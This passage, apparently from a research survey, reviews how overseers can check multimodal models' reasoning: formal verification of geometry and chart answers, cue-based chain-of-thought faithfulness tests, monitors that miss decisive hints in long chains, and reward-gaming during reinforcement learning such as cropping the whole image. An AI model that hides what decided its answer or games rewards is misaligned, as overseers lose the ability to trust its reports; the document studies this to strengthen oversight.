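MechGeo uses this kind of refutation systematically. A language model writes the problem in a simplified geometry language, and a fixed program translates that into Lean. A second system then tries to prove the theorem or find a counterexample, and Lean checks the result either way.

Shen and colleagues ran MechGeo on 200 problems, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the statements and GPT-5.6 Sol looking for proofs and counterexamples. All 200 statements compiled. Three experts judged whether each one matched its problem, and the majority decided. The table compares their verdicts with what the system found:

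| Experts' verdict | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the problem | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Doesn't match | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |

The experts approved 22 statements that turned out to be false. A false statement can't be a correct translation of a true theorem, so at least 14 percent of their approvals were mistakes. The counterexamples revealed flat figures and points in the wrong order. The experts missed these errors when they read the statements, so an ordinary overseer probably would too.

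Lean accepted proofs of the 17 statements in the bottom left corner, but according to the experts, these statements aren't the theorems that the problems asked for. They are the more dangerous kind because an overseer who saw only "proof verified" would have no warning of the mismatch.

On 43 IMO geometry problems, MechGeo proved 29 statements as first translated and refuted the other 14. Experts repaired those 14, and MechGeo then proved them all. By contrast, the 2025 models proved none of the IMO problems in LeanGeo's benchmark. Finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle on problems like these, but people still had to repair about a third of the translations.

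A search for counterexamples can reveal missing assumptions, because leaving one out can make a theorem false, but it won't reveal extra ones. If a model adds AB = AC to a problem about any triangle, the theorem only becomes easier to prove, so the search won't refute it. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and Lean will accept a proof of anything.

An overseer can confirm that the formal assumptions don't contradict each other by finding one set of coordinates that satisfies all of them. To look for extra assumptions, they can test whether a different-looking figure that fits the original wording also satisfies the formal version. For example, if the problem is about any triangle but the formal assumptions exclude one with sides of 4, 5 and 6, the formal version has added a restriction.

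### Recovering the data behind a chart

For a chart, the translation is usually a table of values. The model fills in the table from the chart and writes a short program to calculate the answer, and the overseer runs the program. This removes arithmetic mistakes and lets the overseer check each value in the table against the chart.

The tent chart from the first section shows sales of 30 tents in April, 45 in May, 35 in June and 60 in July. A user asks whether sales doubled from June to July. The model misreads June as 30, divides 60 by 30 and answers yes. The program divides the same two numbers, also gets 2, and confirms the answer. The answer is wrong because the true ratio is 60 to 35, or about 1.7.

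Adding a margin of error protects against a misreading only if the margin is at least as large as the misreading. If the overseer allows each reading to be off by 1, the ratio is between 59/31 and 61/29, or about 1.9 and 2.1. The true ratio lies outside this range because one reading was off by 5.

Outside evidence is more useful. If the report also gives total sales of 170, the recovered table fails the check because its values add up to 165. A second model's reading is weaker evidence, because models often misread a picture in the same way.

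The model can also recover the code that would draw the chart. The overseer can then run the code and compare the new chart with the original, which a table doesn't let them do. If 60 tents take up 300 pixels, reading the June bar five tents too low makes it 25 pixels too short in the new chart, which is easy to see when the charts are overlaid. The check works less well for errors of scale. If the axis counts hundreds of tents and the model misses this, the redrawn bars will have the right heights but every value will be 100 times too small. The overseer therefore has to compare the labels as well as the shapes.

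### Checking a different argument from the one the model used

Suppose the translation is perfect. The program may still be checking a different argument from the one that led the model to its answer.

Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon drew the distinction behind this objection in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if you can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A diagram and a list of sentences can have the same content but differ greatly in how easy they are to use. A diagram puts facts about the same place next to each other, while someone using a list has to search for the sentences that mention it. For example, you can see at a glance which bar in a chart is tallest,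 but you have to compare the numbers in a table to find the largest.

In formal geometry, statements a machine can check can be extremely different from what a person does with a figure. Shen and colleagues report that translating the whole figure for one 2008 IMO problem into coordinates would give 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables. MechGeo broke these into smaller systems that were easier to solve, but even those look nothing like a person's work with a figure.

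Models also seem to solve problems in ways they can't easily put into a formal language. In the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 answered 82.9 percent of the Geometry3K problems correctly when it answered directly. When it wrote statements for the solver instead, the solver got only 28.5 percent right. Unfamiliar notation probably explains much of the gap, since training in the notation raised a much smaller model from 0.3 to 74.9 percent. Still, Kimi K2.5 wasn't reaching its direct answers by first writing out a usable formal description.

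If the statements match the picture and the conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true, however the model found it. Mathematicians likewise accept a theorem that has a correct proof, even if its discoverer began with a guess. I think this fully answers the objection for an overseer who only wants to know whether BA is 11.

Checking only the answer isn't enough for an overseer who wants to know how far to trust the model elsewhere. The model that relied on the tent chart's title gave an answer that a program would confirm, but it may be wrong about the next chart with a cheerful title.

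## Does the written reasoning report what decided the answer?

If a chart's cheerful title decided a model's answer, rereading the chain of thought won't reveal it. To find hidden influences like this, researchers add a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a hint or a mark on the picture, and see whether the model's answer moves towards it. If it does, they know the cue helped decide the answer and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

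To test the model that read the tent chart, an overseer could keep the bars and change the title to "A poor season for tents". The average is still 42.5, so the right answer to whether it exceeds 40 is still yes. If the model now answers no and its chain discusses only the bars, the chain has left out what decided the answer. If the model still answers yes, the title had no visible effect, so the test provides no evidence about the chain.

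### Cues in the text and cues in the image

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran tests like this on 12 multimodal models. They used 100 questions that each show a photograph with one object in a red box and another in a blue box, and ask which is closer to the camera. They planted three cues in the text and three similar ones in the image:

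| Cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | Options in swapped order | Objects in swapped positions, left and right |

Each question came in two versions, with the cue favouring the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. A model that ignores the cue should do equally well on both. The team analysed only cues that made a statistically significant difference under McNemar's test. If *a* is the number of pairs in which the model was correct only when the cue favoured the right answer, and *b* is the number in which it was correct only when the cue favoured the wrong answer, the test statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b). Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. For example, a cue with *a* = 12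 and *b* = 3 scores 81/15 = 5.4. The 3 reversals suggest that chance also produced some of the 12, so a few reasoning chains that leave out the cue may have had no influence from it to report.

GPT-4.1 then sorted the chains by whether they relied on the cue, mentioned it without relying on it, or never mentioned it. Only chains that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

The team classed four of the models (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) as trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Their written reasoning reported relying on cues much more often than that of the other eight, which almost never did, however strongly a cue affected the answer. One of those eight, VLM-R1, was also trained with reinforcement learning, so that training alone doesn't explain the difference. The four models' reasoning reported relying on image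 cues less often than text cues. It reported relying on hints most often, and hardly ever on the thickness of a box or the side an object was on. For o4-mini the team saw only a summary of the reasoning, so some of its omissions may come from the summary.

How often models report using a cue depends on what the cue is as well as where it appears. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two existing sets of photographs in which the misleading cue is part of the picture. In one, the task is to tell whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird, and some photographs show it against the wrong background. The models reported using the background in 41 to 94 percent of cases. In the other, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is more common among the women in the set. Eleven of the models never reported using gender, and QVQ reported it in 1 percent of cases.

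Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models admit relying on a cue when doing so seems reasonable. A lake is some evidence of a water bird, but a person's gender is a poor reason to call their hair blond. Many reasoning chains mentioned gender, so the models had noticed it. However, gender also had much less effect than the background did for birds. Accuracy on photographs that broke the gender pattern was at most 10 points lower, compared with up to 64 points for the birds, and one model did slightly better on the photographs that broke the gender pattern. In many cases, gender may not have decided the answer.

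Some chains reveal a problem without mentioning the cue. One describes a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer. An overseer can catch them without knowing about any cue, because the conclusion contradicts the premises. But these reversals were less common with image cues, which models also mention least.

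### Admitting a cue isn't the same as resisting it

It is tempting to treat a model that mentions more cues as safer. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, found a clear counterexample. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B coloured polygons and asked about their colours, with cues that endorsed a wrong answer. These are the results for 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues:

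| Misleading cues | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 | 40 |
| Marks on the image and a hint in the text | 49 | 6 |

Adding the text hint made the model wrong more often, but an overseer who counted only unmentioned cues would have seen a large improvement. Of the 49 chains that led to the endorsed wrong answer, 35 mentioned only the text hint, and 8 mentioned the marks on the image. A chain can therefore mention one influence and omit another that points to the same answer.

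Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on newer closed models, with both cues present. A model listed as gpt-6-luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. The tests are too small and too different from each other to rank the models, but they show that the problem also occurs in newer models.

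### Settling on an answer early

A chain might also fail to report what decided the answer because the model had decided before writing it. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 18 models from the Qwen and InternVL families. They prompted each model for an answer before the first step, and again with the chain cut off after each step, and recorded the probability it gave to each option every time.

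Models often settled on their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly made them more confident in it. With no limit on the length of the reasoning chain, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B took an average of 1.3 steps to settle on correct answers, while the version trained to reason took 4.8. But when the reasoning version was wrong, it had settled within one step at least half the time.

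In one problem, two lines cross, one angle is 50 degrees, and the task is to find the opposite angle, which is also 50. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason favoured 50 before it wrote anything. After a first step that only restated the problem, it favoured 130. It then wrote that the two angles lie next to each other on a straight line and so add up to 180. The model already favoured 130 before it made this false claim, so the claim can't have caused the switch from 50, although it looks like the reason for the answer.

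A model that commits to an answer early may still report its reasoning faithfully, because it may work something out internally in a single pass and then write down the same reasoning. The later steps can also change the answer. On mathematical problems with a full text description, reasoning led Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to correct 185 of 309 initially wrong answers and to change only 5 of 127 initially right answers to wrong ones. When the whole problem was in the image, it corrected 162 of 328 wrong answers and changed 16 of 108 right answers to wrong ones.

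### Misleading text against a clear picture

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used those image-only problems for a planted-cue test. The picture contained everything the model needed, so it had no need to rely on hints in the text. The four hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, the user's own guess, a claim that the model had bribed someone for the solution, and a line of debugging output that linked an option to a reward.

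The team kept only problems that a model usually solved without a hint, and sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without. If a model chose the hinted option once in ten tries without the hint and six times with it, the hint's effect would be 0.5. Every hint except the debugging output consistently pulled models towards the wrong answer, and the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

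A second model then read the chains as a monitor, in one of two setups. The hint monitor saw the hint and judged whether it had influenced the answer. The modality monitor didn't know about any hint and judged only whether the model had based its answer on the image. The second setup is closer to real oversight, where the overseer has no list of possible bad influences.

The two monitors did well on different models. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no special training in reasoning, rarely mentioned the hints, so the hint monitor did poorly on it. But the model's short chains of reasoning made contradictions easy to see. In one, the model calculated an angle of 55 degrees, wrote that this wasn't an option, and chose 90, which was the hinted answer. The hint monitor classified the model as having ignored the hint, while the modality monitor correctly flagged that the answer didn't come from the image.

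The pattern reversed with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which writes much longer chains. In one example, the model correctly worked out from the diagram that a length was 2√3, checked the result by another method, and then chose 6 because the professor had chosen it. The hint monitor detected this, but the modality monitor classified the answer as visually grounded because nearly everything in the chain came from the diagram.

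In that example, the chain did report what decided the answer, but the monitor missed it, even though its instructions were to reject an answer that contradicted what the model had read from the image. Reliance on text can therefore go unnoticed in a long chain when one decisive sentence is surrounded by a lot of good visual reasoning. A different monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored about the same in a smaller check, so the problem isn't limited to one monitor. But the two sets of Qwen models differ in generation and training as well as chain length, so the experiment can't establish how much length alone matters.

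Most of the hints had similar effects, and were about as easy to detect, when the team put them in the image instead of the text. This suggests that models leave image cues out of their written reasoning partly because many of those cues, such as a thicker box, contain no words. That can't be the whole explanation, because Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models mentioned even written hints less often when the hints were in the image than when they were in the text.

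### Chest X-rays

Explanations are harder to check in medicine because an overseer may need a specialist to judge them. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text or the image in questions about chest X-rays. An automated evaluator then scored the models' explanations on clinical fidelity, whether they identified what actually caused the answer, and how well calibrated their confidence was.

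A validation study compared the evaluator's scores with those of four radiologists. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The evaluator's agreement with the radiologists was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and 0.09 for confidence. All three fell within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves. The confidence result did so mostly because some radiologists barely agreed with each other, and Moll and colleagues advise caution about that score.

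Moll and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide to explanation quality across six models. Some open models matched the proprietary ones on final answers but scored 1.4 percent on attribution, compared with 25 percent for the proprietary models. Fidelity scores were much closer, at 31.7 and 36.1 percent. So one model's explanations can be about as clinically sound as another's but far worse at identifying what produced the answer. Text cues also changed explanations more than visual cues did, and a model that acknowledged a cue didn't necessarily ground its explanation in the X-ray.

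Even the better attribution score is low. The radiologists' ratings support the way the evaluator scores explanations, but radiologists can't see the computation behind an explanation either, so the evidence about what caused an answer has to come from the alterations.

### What reinforcement learning does to the chain

In the tests by Balasubramanian and colleagues, the four models they classed as trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged cues more often. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, give reasons to doubt that more such training would make chains more trustworthy. They use "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean that the conclusion in the chain matches the final answer.

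Researchers tested five open models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions were simple ones, on topics like counting and spatial position. In one test, the prompt included a false caption, such as "This is an image with five chairs". In another, the researchers wrote a false opening for the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Both changes substantially reduced accuracy. Adding "but I could be wrong" to the caption, or "but I think" to the opening, recovered some of the loss.

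When researchers began a model's chain of reasoning with a false statement, many of the correct answers contradicted the chain. The inserted statement partly explains these contradictions, but they also occurred on unaltered questions. The models that best withstood the false statements contradicted their chains most often. They seem to have stayed accurate by relying less on the written reasoning.

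Another result fits that explanation. On four of the five benchmarks, suppressing the reasoning with a prompt changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points. On the fifth, which has multi-step questions, it raised two models' accuracy by more than 5 points.

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it at intervals. The model earned full reward for a correct answer in the required format, whether or not its reasoning led to that answer. As training continued, accuracy rose, but agreement between the model's reasoning and its answers generally fell.

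They tried two remedies. Adding true and false captions and openings to the training data made the model almost as accurate with false captions as without them, but its reasoning still came to agree less with its answers. Rewarding a correct answer only when the reasoning agreed with it preserved that agreement. But when they combined the two remedies, the model learned to follow the true captions and openings, which earned the reward without checking the picture. Results also varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random starting point, sometimes more than between training datasets.

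This is compatible with the finding about cues. A model can become more likely to mention a hint while the conclusions of its reasoning match its answers less often, and Balasubramanian and colleagues compared different models instead of tracking one model through training. The closed models that Zhao and colleagues tested, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also more accurate when given misleading text and more consistent than the open ones.

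Comparing the reasoning chain with the final answer is informative mainly when they disagree. If the chain concludes "left" and the model answers "right", something outside the written reasoning decided the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence because a chain can also match an answer that came from somewhere else. In one case, a closed model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption.

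### When the chain doesn't mention the cue

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a cue changes the answer but the chain doesn't mention it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that chains are useful for monitoring but shouldn't be treated as sufficient explanations without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that many chains that cue tests label unfaithful are only incomplete. A chain compresses a huge computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out.

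A simpler possibility is that the cue didn't change that particular answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues used paired questions and significance tests, which address this for a set of questions but not for each chain. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues took ten samples per condition, which gives a better estimate for individual problems. Rahimiakbar and colleagues kept only scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues, but ran each condition once.

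Zaman and Srivastava tested whether brevity explains the omissions by giving text-only models hints and sampling 128 chains of thought per question. They estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains that reached the hinted answer would mention the hint. With a hint from a professor, that probability rose for one small model from a low level with one chain to nearly 90 percent with 16. Extra chains made little difference to the small models when the hints were hidden in formatting or metadata.

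They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but this is weak evidence. If each chain independently had a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent. Only 36 percent of the chains flagged by the judging model really mentioned the hint, and its false alarms add up over 16 chains too. An overseer also usually has only one chain, so it doesn't help much that a different one would have mentioned the hint.

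As a more direct control, Rahimiakbar and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, the model still followed the cues 39 times, as before, but the number of wrong answers with no cue mentioned fell from 6 to 0. This fits the idea that the earlier chains were just incomplete. On 65 recoloured photographs, however, the model followed the cues without mentioning them 60 times despite the prompt, which brevity can't easily explain.

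A model that leaves a cue out of its written reasoning may not have noticed it, or may have had no way to tell that the cue was influencing it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the model failed to perceive a mark or perceived it and didn't report it. Asking the model separately whether the image contained any marks would help. With the celebrity photographs, many reasoning chains mentioned gender, so the model had noticed it in those cases, but this doesn't show that the model could tell gender was affecting its answer.

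Whether a model hid a cue or didn't notice it matters more for judging whether the model is deceptive than for deciding whether to rely on its written reasoning. If the title of the tent chart decided the answer and the reasoning leaves it out, the overseer has the wrong explanation either way.

Zaman and Srivastava have a stronger argument that such chains aren't just made up afterwards. They took a chain that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave it to the model with the original question, now without the hint. The effect that passes through the chain is

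p(hinted answer | original question, chain written with hint) − p(hinted answer | original question, original chain),

averaged over questions. If the probabilities are 40 and 10 percent, the chain transmits an effect of 30 points. For the professor hint, this effect was above zero in all the small models and tasks they tested, so the chains did carry some of the hint's influence.

A chain of reasoning can change a model's answer simply by stating one, so its influence may not come from the reasoning itself. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B misleading cues along with the chain it had written without those cues, and it answered 30 of 50 questions correctly. When they gave it only its earlier answer instead of the chain, it got 38 right. When they gave it the chain with the answer removed, it got 1 right. Experiments that swap chains therefore need to remove the stated answer before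 attributing a change to the reasoning.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, tested faithfulness without planted cues. They used an image editor to remove one object from a photograph, such as a backpack, and measured how far the probabilities of the answers shifted. If explanations are faithful, they should mention the object more often when removing it has a larger effect. Across eight open models, the correlation between the size of the effect and mentions of the object averaged only 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other for reasoning written before the answer, and 0.30 and 0.26 for explanations written after it.

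This is surprising because people usually suspect explanations written after an answer of being rationalisations, but noise may account for part of it. As a control, the team ran 500 photographs through the editor without removing anything. When one of the models wrote its chain first, this editing alone shifted its probabilities by 0.079 on average, more than half of the 0.138 shift from removing an object. When the model answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096, respectively. A chain written before the answer can vary for reasons unrelated to the missing object, which would weaken the correlation even if the chain described the object's influence accurately.

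## Do the pictures a model makes while reasoning affect its answer?

Adding a cue to a question can reveal an influence that the chain of thought leaves out, but to find out whether a picture in the chain mattered, an overseer has to alter the picture. If a model zooms in on July's bar in the tent chart before answering, the overseer can replace that crop with one of an empty corner and let the model finish again. If the answer changes, the crop probably mattered. If it doesn't, the model didn't need that crop, perhaps because it could still see July's bar in the original chart. Researchers run similar interventions on latent visual tokens, but with crops and drawings the overseer can see what they are swapping.

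### Moving the crop

Liu and colleagues ran this test on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that crop and zoom while they reason. They altered either the written steps, T, or the crops, V, and measured the change in accuracy. If A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two effects are:

Textual effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

Visual effect = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T]

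E is the average over all questions, and do() marks the part the researchers altered while keeping the other fixed. A visual effect of −3 points means accuracy fell by 3 points when they altered the crops.

GPT-4o altered the text by inserting one mistake and otherwise keeping the wording. The researchers altered crops by randomly moving and resizing the model's chosen box until its overlap with the original fell below a threshold such as 0.1. Overlap here is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so at a threshold of 0.1, two boxes of equal size share at most 18 percent of their area.

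The questions came from V* Bench, which asks about small details in high-resolution photographs, and HR-Bench, which uses even larger images. The effects are in percentage points:

| Model | Benchmark | Textual effect | Visual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
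| | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six textual effects are statistically significant, and none of the visual effects is. But the comparison is biased towards a larger effect for text, because GPT-4o had to insert one of the question's wrong options into it. If the question asks what colour a cart is, the altered text names a wrong colour, while the moved crop shows another part of the photograph. So the table doesn't prove that these models rely on text more than pictures. It does show that they did almost as well with crops of the wrong place.

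A change in accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If altered crops turn five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the visual effect measured by accuracy is zero. Liu and colleagues counted changes in both directions, and altering the text still changed more of these two models' answers than altering the crops did.

They also used GPT-4o to check whether each set of crops supported the tested model's answer (relevance) and whether GPT-4o could answer the question from the crops alone (sufficiency). On V* Bench, DeepEyes scored 50 percent for relevance and 59 percent for sufficiency, and Pixel-Reasoner scored 26 and 41 percent. People who labelled the same crops agreed with GPT-4o about 90 percent of the time.

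DeepEyes still answered 89 percent of these questions correctly, so it was right on at least 30 percent of them even though GPT-4o couldn't get the answer from DeepEyes's crops. Most of the insufficient crops came from questions about where two objects are relative to each other. The crops covered less than 1 percent of the photograph on average, and a close-up of one object can't show which side of it another object is on.

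### Rewarding better crops

Liu and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning used to train these models, which rewarded them for cropping the image regardless of what the crop showed. A model could crop any region, ignore it and still earn the full reward if its answer was correct.

Their alternative, Sufficient-Component Cause Model (SCCM) learning, adds a bonus for crops that contain the answer and little else:

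reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The value of m is the average amount of cropped imagery across the model's attempts at the question, divided by the amount in this attempt. An attempt with sufficient crops and half the average amount has an m of 2 and earns a bonus of 1. Without the size term, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, typically twice per question.

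SCCM training produced much better crops than Pixel-Reasoner's similar training process. On V* Bench, relevance was 61 percent, compared with 26 percent for Pixel-Reasoner, and sufficiency was 76 percent, compared with 41 percent. But the visual effect was only −3.66 points, compared with −1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner. SCCM's effect was statistically significant on V* Bench but not on the HR-Bench averages. It was no longer significant on V* Bench when the researchers replaced the crops with noise or masked the relevant part.

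So the training greatly improved what the crops showed, but the evidence that the model came to depend on them is much weaker. After the training, an overseer who looks at a crop is more likely to find the evidence for the answer in it, which makes the answer easier to check even if the model would have given it without the crop.

### When a wrong crop derails the model

Other models react much more strongly. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, gave six models a crop from a random place in the image every time they asked for one. These are the percentages of correct answers on V* Bench:

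| Model | Without cropping | With its own crops | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

Mini-o3 got 82 percent right without any cropping, and its own crops added less than 6 points, so crops don't supply most of its information about a picture. Random crops lowered its score by 64 points because they disrupted its reasoning. The last three models often detected that the crop didn't match their request and made another, and in 50 to 85 percent of cases they reached the limit on requests. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the loss.

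A model should detect a wrong crop, and doing so shows that it processes the crops it receives. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how much evidence a correct crop provides.

To measure that, Wang and colleagues examined one crop at a time. They stopped the model before and after the crop and recorded g, the probability it gave to the correct option minus the probability it gave to the most likely wrong one. They then repeated the step with a random crop in place of the real one. The Visual Evidence Gain is

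g after the real crop − g after the random crop.

For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so almost all of the increase in confidence came from requesting and receiving a crop, regardless of what it showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, g rose by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one.

That average combines two different situations. In 64 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's crop requests, g was already above 0.95 and the crop added almost nothing. In the rest, the average gain was 0.55. The same model can request one crop that it needs and another after it has already settled on an answer, so an overseer can't classify its crops as useful or useless in general.

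### Planned, drawn and corrupted pictures

Drawings might affect the answer more than crops do, because they add content to the original image. Yan and colleagues tested this in *See2Think*, which alters the pictures as well as grading their rendering accuracy (see the first section). ThinkWithImages-PRMBench concerns models that grade visual steps and does not alter the pictures.

Its problems cover 12 categories, from geometry and chemistry to robot control. To exclude problems that don't need the picture, the researchers had one model describe it in detail and another try five times to answer from the description. They removed problems that the second model got right at least three times. Each of the four models then attempted all the remaining problems under four conditions:

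- **Text only:** the model reasons in words about the original picture.
- **Planned:** it also writes requests to highlight, crop or draw, but nothing carries them out.
- **Drawn:** a separate program carries out the requests and returns the new picture.
- **Corrupted:** an image editor returns a natural-looking picture with important evidence changed, and the model isn't told.

The original picture stays available throughout. Overall accuracy, in percent, was:

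| Model | Text only | Planned | Drawn | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did better with drawings than with text alone, and only by 0.3 points. Drawing could still be useful in other settings, because the instructions here required a visual action in the first step whether or not it would help, and the drawings often failed to show what the model had specified.

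Every model did worse with corrupted drawings than with ordinary ones. The difference was largest in 3D scenes, where the questions are about the properties and positions of objects. Averaged over the four models, accuracy there was 63.4 percent with text only, 63.6 percent with drawings and 50.0 percent with corrupted drawings. Overseers therefore have reason to check drawings even when they don't raise accuracy, because a bad one can still lead the model to a wrong answer.

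GPT-5.5 solved 81 of 100 geometry problems with text only, 60 when it planned drawings that were never made, 46 with drawings and 55 with corrupted drawings. More than half of the drop from 81 to 46 appeared without any drawings, so the step-by-step format must have caused much of it. The drawings seem to have lowered the score further, perhaps because many were inaccurate. The higher score with corrupted drawings could easily be chance, since the difference is 9 problems out of 100. Each of the other three models scored about the same in geometry with corrupted drawings as with uncorrupted ones.

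Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade whether the later reasoning used information from the returned picture. Average grades ranged from 0.69 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.87 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen3-VL-32B also had the lowest accuracy of the four models, so a model can often use information from a picture but still use it poorly.

This grade, which comes from reading the chain, predicted the effect of corrupting the drawings in 3D scenes but was a poor guide in the other two groups of problems. In 3D scenes, corruption lowered accuracy by 3.5 points where the grade was 0, 10.3 where it was 0.5 and 15.5 where it was 1. On real-world pictures, by contrast, solutions with the top grade were slightly more accurate when the drawings were corrupted.

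Many of the experiment's corruptions were poor, which makes its results harder to interpret. When people audited 120 of them, only 57 percent passed all five criteria, which included changing relevant evidence and looking plausible. On those 68 cases, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, which suggests that the overall figures understate how much the models depend on the drawings, although that drop amounts to only six problems.

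The experiment also did not include a repeat run with ordinary drawings. Corrupting the drawings changed 33 to 54 percent of answers, depending on the model, but some of those answers would have changed anyway, because models often give different answers when they attempt the same problem twice.

### Decoration or redundancy

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sketch, Don't Paint*, included a repeat condition. They tested ThinkMorph, an open model that generates pictures as it reasons. They kept the question and the text before the picture the same, then changed what the model received as its picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on mazes, jigsaw puzzles (VisPuzzle) and questions about visual details (MMVP):

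| Picture the model received | Mazes | Jigsaws | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72.2 | 71.8 | 81.3 |
| Its own, generated again from new random noise | 71.2 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| None | 24.2 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| A grey rectangle | 23.5 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| A copy of the original | 27.3 | 71.0 | 82.3 |
| Random noise | 20.3 | 69.0 | 73.0 |

The pictures clearly affected ThinkMorph's answers on mazes. The model draws a path through the maze, and replacing that picture with a copy of the maze without the path was hardly better than providing no picture. In the repeat condition, two ordinary pictures led to the same answer in only 61 percent of mazes. With no picture, agreement fell to 17 percent. Without the repeat condition as a baseline, a test that counted changed answers would have attributed to the intervention many changes that happen anyway.

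Removing the picture made no significant difference on the jigsaws and detail questions, and Lu and colleagues call such pictures decorative. They also found harmful pictures on V* Bench, where accuracy rose from 58.1 to 64.9 percent when they removed the picture.

But "decorative" may be too strong. If removing a picture changes nothing, there are two possible explanations:

- The picture is decoration. The model doesn't get anything from it and would answer the same way whatever it showed.
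- The picture is redundant. It contains usable evidence, but the model can get the same evidence from the original, which is still in view.

Removing a crop of July's bar may not change the model's answer, because the model can still read the bar in the full chart. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the crop when it was there.

There is direct evidence that some of ThinkMorph's pictures are decorative. The model wrote its answer before drawing in 41 percent of problems from another jigsaw benchmark and in 28 percent of the detail questions, and it kept that answer 98 percent of the time. An overseer can spot these early answers by reading the chain. But replacing the picture with noise lowered accuracy on the detail questions by 8 points, so the model was still processing whatever appeared there.

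To separate the two explanations, an overseer can remove the original as well. A full test has four conditions:

| Pictures available | Accuracy if the made picture is decoration | Accuracy if it is redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Original and made picture | High | High |
| Original only | High | High |
| Made picture only | Low | High |
| Neither | Low | Low |

The last condition is needed because models can answer many questions without any picture, as the mirage experiments showed. If accuracy is still high with neither picture, we can't learn anything about the picture from that question.

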